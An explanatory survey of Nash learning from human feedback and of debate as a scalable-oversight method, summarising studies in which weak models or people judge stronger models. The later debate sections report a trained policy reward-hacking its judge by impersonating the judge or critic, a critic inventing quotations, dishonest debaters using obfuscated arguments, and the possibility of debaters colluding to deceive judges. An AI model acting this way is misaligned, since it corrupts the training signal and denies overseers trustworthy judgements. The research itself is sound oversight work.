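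To see why, let h be the margin ρ with y in the winner's place and y′ in the loser's. Averaged over the two possible labels, the IPO loss moves the policy in the direction

( P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2 − τh ) · ( ∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y′) )

The two responses come from the same policy, so both halves of the last bracket contribute equally on average. Averaging over y′ turns P(y ≻ y′) into P(y ≻ π) and h into log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) minus a constant that has no effect on the average gradient. The result is the Nash-MD-PG update with β = 0.

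Online IPO's stopping point is therefore the equilibrium of the regularized game. Offline IPO instead trains a policy to beat the responses in its dataset. The online arm of the 2024 study comparing online and offline training used the IPO loss, so it in effect trained by self-play. Online DPO lacks this link to the equilibrium, but if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the ordinary RLHF solution is one of its stopping points.

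Calandriello and colleagues also introduced IPO-MD, which draws both responses from the Nash-MD mixture. For the same β, it has the same stopping points as Nash-MD-PG. When β is above 0, the trained policy at such a point is not the equilibrium, but the mixture is the equilibrium of a game with a stronger penalty of τ/(1 − β).

In a summarization test with policies of the same size, online IPO won 79.1% of the time against the reinforcement learning baseline, 62.1% against Nash-MD-PG and 60.8% against online DPO. It effectively tied with IPO-MD, winning 51.5% of the time. These results look very different from the first paper's, in which self-play slightly lost to RLHF.

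Tuning probably explains much of the difference. The first paper used the same settings for all its game-based methods, while the second chose the regularization strength and training checkpoint that gave each method its highest win rate against the reinforcement learning baseline. That baseline stayed fixed after a smaller search, so the 79.1% partly reflects the selection. The second paper also searched values of τ from 0.1 to 10, far above the 0.008 that the first used for Nash-MD. Two methods with the same average gradient can also differ in how noisy it is. Online IPO learns from both responses in each pair, which can reduce the noise, while Nash-MD-PG learns from only one.

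### Faster algorithms

Researchers have since tried to reach the equilibrium faster. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) introduced Nash Mirror Prox in *Accelerating Nash Learning from Human Feedback via Mirror Prox*. They proved that its distance from the equilibrium shrinks roughly as (1 + 2τ)^(−N/2) after N preference queries. At τ = 0.008, the distance would halve about every 87 queries, whereas each halving takes twice as many steps under Nash-MD's bound. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) presents another algorithm whose last policy converges, and the rate is similarly fast when differences in scores nearly explain people's preferences.

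These rates assume that the algorithm can set each response's probability directly. In a revised version of their paper, now titled *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin and colleagues studied policies whose probabilities can change only through shared parameters, as in neural networks. They proved that online IPO converges if the KL penalty is strong enough. With a weaker penalty, the policy may not improve steadily, because its opponent changes whenever the policy does. Their remedy, Nash Prox, adds a second penalty for moving away from a slowly updated copy of the policy.

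They tested Nash Prox on Gemma-3-4B, a Google model with 4 billion parameters, with a larger Gemma model as judge. Nash Prox beat online DPO 53.4% of the time and online IPO 56.3%. Online DPO also beat online IPO 52.8% of the time, the reverse of the earlier result, so the ranking of these methods seems to depend on the set-up. The researchers left out Nash-MD because the available implementation would have needed about 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration, mostly to sample from the mixed opponent that did best in the first paper.

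### What the equilibrium guarantees

Without the KL penalty, the equilibrium is a voting rule that social choice theorists call maximal lotteries. If one response beats every other by a majority, the rule always picks it, and otherwise it randomizes. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) shows that the rule gives the same result when the data include random choices by people who like two responses equally.

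Reward models follow a different rule. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with enough data, a Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by how often they beat a random response from the comparison data. This is the Borda rule, which tends to favour compromises that few people object to. It is also sensitive to near-duplicates, which language models often produce. In the three-response example, adding a paraphrase of response 2 lowers response 1's score, because response 2 beats it, and response 3 then scores highest. The maximal lottery splits response 2's probability between the two versions and leaves the other responses' probabilities unchanged.

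Nash learning also has a better worst case for average satisfaction than RLHF or DPO. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that people value responses differently, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that each person chooses according to a Bradley-Terry model, with a larger k meaning that they more reliably choose the response they value more. They compare the average value each method achieves with the best achievable average. For large k, Nash learning can fall short by a factor of about k/2, and no method that uses only one comparison per person can guarantee better. For k = 5, where a person picks a perfect response over a worthless one 99.3% of the time, Nash learning guarantees about 39% of the best average. When RLHF and DPO must stay close to a reference policy, their shortfall can grow exponentially with k, and for some ways of choosing the pairs to compare,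 it has no limit.

A good average can still leave minorities with little. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that neither method represents groups in proportion to their size. With only two responses and a split of 50.1% to 49.9%, both methods always pick the slight favourite, so a tiny shift in opinion reverses the choice. The smooth change in the three-response example therefore depends on the circular preferences. Kim and colleagues also note that maximal lotteries can make a response less likely after some people start to like it more, which cannot happen under the Borda rule.

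The KL penalty softens the abrupt switch but does not make the policy proportional. If the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and τ = 0.008, a response that 51% of people prefer gets a probability of 78%, and one that 55% prefer gets 99.8%. A larger τ would flatten these differences, but it would also hold back improvements that nearly everyone wants. The penalty can also weaken other guarantees. According to *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026), properties such as insensitivity to duplicates depend on the kind of regularization.

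Even in the original example, the equilibrium mixture is not proportional to group size. It gives response 2, the choice of the smallest group, a probability of 36.3%, and response 3, the choice of a larger group, only 27.3%. Valko (2026), an equal contributor to the first paper, described the mixture as proportional in a talk on Nash learning.

Kim and colleagues propose an alternative that estimates which group sizes could have produced the comparisons and builds a policy to match. The match is only approximate because comparisons alone do not reveal the exact sizes. A setting in their method lets developers choose how to balance proportionality against choosing the majority's favourite, since a policy that always gives the majority's favourite cannot also represent everyone else.

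## Testing whether weak models can judge stronger ones

Learning from human comparisons improves a model only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. A person who can't follow a long proof may prefer one that merely looks right, and training then makes such proofs more common. Researchers who study scalable oversight look for ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors.

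Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a debate game in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI agents take turns making short statements about a question, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the agents learn by playing against each other. Irving and his colleagues hoped that both agents would tell the truth at the game's Nash equilibrium.

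The agents can narrow their disagreement to a point that is easy to check, so the judge does not need to master the whole subject. In an example from OpenAI, where the proposal originated, an agent recommends Alaska for a holiday, and its user can't easily tell whether that is the best choice. But if a second agent objects that, say, Alaska's hotels are closed on the user's dates, the user can check that single claim.

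Irving and colleagues also draw an analogy with complexity theory. A judge with limited time can settle questions in the class NP, where a correct "yes" comes with a proof that is quick to check. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that researchers believe is much larger. PSPACE includes questions such as who wins a board game of limited length if both sides play perfectly. The judge could not check every line of play, but could watch two perfect players play one game and see who won. Real debaters are not perfect and real judges make mistakes, so the analogy does not settle whether debate works in practice.

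### The 2024 study

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate with language models in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Zachary Kenton and Noah Siegel were equal lead contributors, and Tang was ninth of the 11 authors, all at Google DeepMind. The paper's NeurIPS page does not describe individual roles. Kenton, Siegel and five co-authors, not including Tang, announced the work on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research.

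The study used 128 questions from each of nine tasks and made about 5 million calls to language models. Every question had one right and one wrong answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. The weaker judges stood in for people supervising a more capable system.

In three "extractive" tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. They quoted passages from it, and a tool marked whether each quotation was genuine. In five "closed" tasks, which included logic, school mathematics and difficult science questions, the judge and debaters had the same information, so they could differ only in ability. The last task used images, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could process.

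The researchers compared these protocols:

| Protocol | What happens before the judge answers |
|---|---|
| Direct answering | The judge sees only the question and the two answers |
| Direct answering with article | The judge also reads the article (extractive tasks only) |
| Consultancy | One AI argues for an assigned answer, and the judge questions it |
| Debate | Two AIs argue for opposite answers |
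| Open consultancy | The consultant argues for the answer it would choose itself |
| Open debate | One debater argues for the answer it would choose, and the other opposes it |

Debates had three rounds, in which both debaters wrote at the same time. For each turn, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote four arguments and picked the most persuasive.

Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on all three types of task. (For images, consultancy was significantly worse according to the main text, but not significantly different according to an appendix.) But consultancy is a weak baseline, because each consultant argued once for the right answer and once for the wrong one, so a judge who believed every consultant would score 50%. The researchers chose this to imitate the worst case of RLHF, in which people can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

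Direct answering is a harder test, because it shows whether the debate helped the judge at all. Compared with direct answering without the article, debate had these effects on accuracy:

| Judge | Extractive tasks | Closed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No improvement | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

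The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two protocols were equally good. Since the study made many such comparisons, a single p-value of 0.037 is weak evidence of a benefit. On the image task, the difference between debate and direct answering was not significant either (p = 0.11).

On the extractive tasks, every judge did best when it read the article itself. Debate helped mostly by passing on information that the judge had been denied. People who supervise very capable AI may have all the relevant information and still fail to understand it, so the closed tasks model their problem better. Debate helped little on those tasks.

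Judges did about as well after one round of debate as after three, so letting debaters answer each other's arguments did not seem to help the judges. Selecting the most persuasive of four arguments, a rough substitute for training a model to persuade, did not raise accuracy either. Kenton and colleagues call both results mildly negative signs for training with debate. Asking judges to reason step by step before answering either had no significant effect or made them less accurate, perhaps because weaker judges then relied on their own reasoning instead of the debaters' better arguments.

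The team also asked whether more persuasive debaters help or mislead the judge. They rated five debaters using Elo, a chess rating system that estimates skill from wins and losses. All five were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer. Judges were also slightly more accurate with stronger debaters, mainly on the extractive tasks. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had found a stronger effect on a single reading task. They also found that more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate.

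### When the AI picks its side

The open protocols imitate deployment, where an AI system would normally argue for the answer it considers best. For these protocols, the researchers reused the existing conversations in which the assigned answer matched the one Gemini 1.5 Pro gave when asked directly. The model's direct answers were right on 88% of extractive questions, 84% of closed questions and 71% of image questions.

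Suppose a consultant answers 84 of 100 closed questions correctly and the judge always agrees. The judge is then right 84% of the time, which looks good, but it has approved all 16 wrong answers. Using the judge's decisions as a training signal would reward those errors.

Now suppose, using invented rates, that an opponent's arguments lead the judge to reject half of the wrong answers, but also a tenth of the right ones. The judge approves about 76 right answers and 8 wrong ones, and is correct on about 84 questions, almost the same as before. But about 90% of the approved answers are now right, up from 84%.

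In open consultancy, judges found the consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, judges were somewhat less accurate than in open consultancy when the AI had picked the right answer, and much more accurate when it had picked the wrong one. Overall accuracy was lower than in open consultancy, except on non-extractive tasks with the strongest judge, where it was about equal. Open debate is therefore better only if catching errors matters more than average accuracy, as Kenton and colleagues suggest it does in training.

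### Why debates failed

The researchers read 24 debates that the strongest judge had decided wrongly, 12 from a logic task and 12 from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge made a logical error. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge did not act on it, so a better debater would not have fixed these cases.

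The TruthfulQA failures were more varied. Six questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater chose a reading that suited its answer. The honest debater argued poorly in two cases, and the judge overlooked part of the question in two more. One failure was a logical error, and one question required outside information to settle.

The study also has larger limits. Debate is meant to be a training method, but these debaters only followed prompts, so the results show little about what models would learn from being rewarded for winning. The debaters' developers had also trained them to be honest, which may have made the dishonest side easier to beat. The judges were models rather than people, and their training had probably prepared them better for answering questions than for judging arguments.

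Newer models have long surpassed all those in the study, so its accuracy figures are weak evidence about current systems. Later studies have used stronger models and filled some of the gaps in the original design.

### Critics and weaker judges

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) returned to tasks where the judge sees everything, using programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles. One model proposes an answer, a second model decides whether to agree with it, and a weaker judge decides whether the answer is right. The baseline is open consultancy, so it isn't weakened by consultants who must defend a wrong answer half the time.

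They scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
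| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The last two differences were not significant, and the third gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three successful pairings, judges approved fewer wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones. Elasky and colleagues argue that this helps training more than rejecting fewer right answers would, because approving a wrong answer teaches the model bad reasoning, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

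Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once a critic had spoken. This resembles the failed logic debates of 2024, where judges saw the decisive objection but did not use it. However, five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Elasky and colleagues (2026) add mathematics problems in an updated account, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, and conclude that debate helps once the judge is above a minimum level of ability.

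Further rounds again added nothing, since almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement.

### Training models to debate

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters through self-play with a variant of DPO, which made judges more accurate. But they tested this on reading comprehension with a text hidden from the judge, where debate already had an advantage.

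In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, a team that did not include Tang, went further and trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acted as the judge that supplied the reward, and it did not change during training. In the baseline, the trained model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the answer was correct. In the debate version, the trained model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

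The baseline showed over-optimization, with the judge's approval still rising after accuracy had peaked and begun to fall. The policy learned to write comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's own responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. The peak was also slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% for the baseline, while training on the true answers reached 77.3%. Staying near the peak matters more than the two-point gain because debate is meant for cases without known answers, where developers can't see when accuracy peaks and so don't know when to stop training.

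The team also asked the judge to choose the better of two solutions, as in ordinary preference learning. The policy learned to exploit this judge even faster than it did the baseline's judge.

The success depended on limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think that debate training will lead models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. But a word limit also prevents a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

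When the team weakened the judge further, by removing its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, the critic began to invent quotations. Letting the first player reply then kept judgements more reliable and improved accuracy, whereas a reply made no difference with the standard judge. The earlier null results on extra rounds may therefore not apply to trained debaters with a weak judge.

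The study covers only mathematics, where an answer is clearly right or wrong. Persuasive but unsound arguments may be harder to detect in questions of policy or taste.

### Human judges

People had judged debates before the 2024 study, mostly about texts they couldn't see. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the researcher Julian Michael describes experiments in which the debaters knew a short story that the judges had not read. The judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy.

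In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. They chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while in consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

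The comparison makes debate look somewhat better than it is, because the debate group started lower and had more room to improve. The group's final accuracy was only modestly better than guessing. When several people read a debate and their judgements were combined, with more weight for confident judges, accuracy was 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not make them more accurate.

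The results for model judges were more mixed than the title suggests. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which was not quite significant, and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Good results with one judge, human or model, therefore don't reliably predict how another will do.

### Hidden flaws and larger gaps

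A dishonest debater may also build an argument so long that its opponent can't find the faulty step, even when the opponent knows the argument is wrong. Prover-estimator debate is a proposed remedy for such obfuscated arguments. One AI breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true, so it can express doubt without locating the flaw. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, built the first full version with language models trained by reinforcement learning. They report failures despite carefully matching the rewards to the theory.

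Another approach is to accept as evidence only checks that have a known chance of exposing a false claim. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) applies this to a person questioning a single AI. If the AI claims that a conference schedule meets 20 requirements and one is violated, checking a requirement at random has a 5% chance of finding the problem. About 45 such checks have a 90% chance of finding it, however persuasive the AI is. The guarantee is strong, but few important questions can be broken down into checks like these.

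The gap between supervisor and AI may also become much larger than in any of these experiments. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how oversight changes with capability. On TruthfulQA, more capable models were better at judging debates, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading the judges. On another set of questions, more capable judges were barely better.

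They then modelled a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. The whole chain fails if any step fails. For a total gap of 400 Elo points, at which people would prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times in eleven, they estimated that debate had a 51.7% chance of success. The other three oversight games they studied had chances of 9% to 14%. The chances fall further for stronger systems. The estimate for debate also assumes that the two debaters really oppose each other, but advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.
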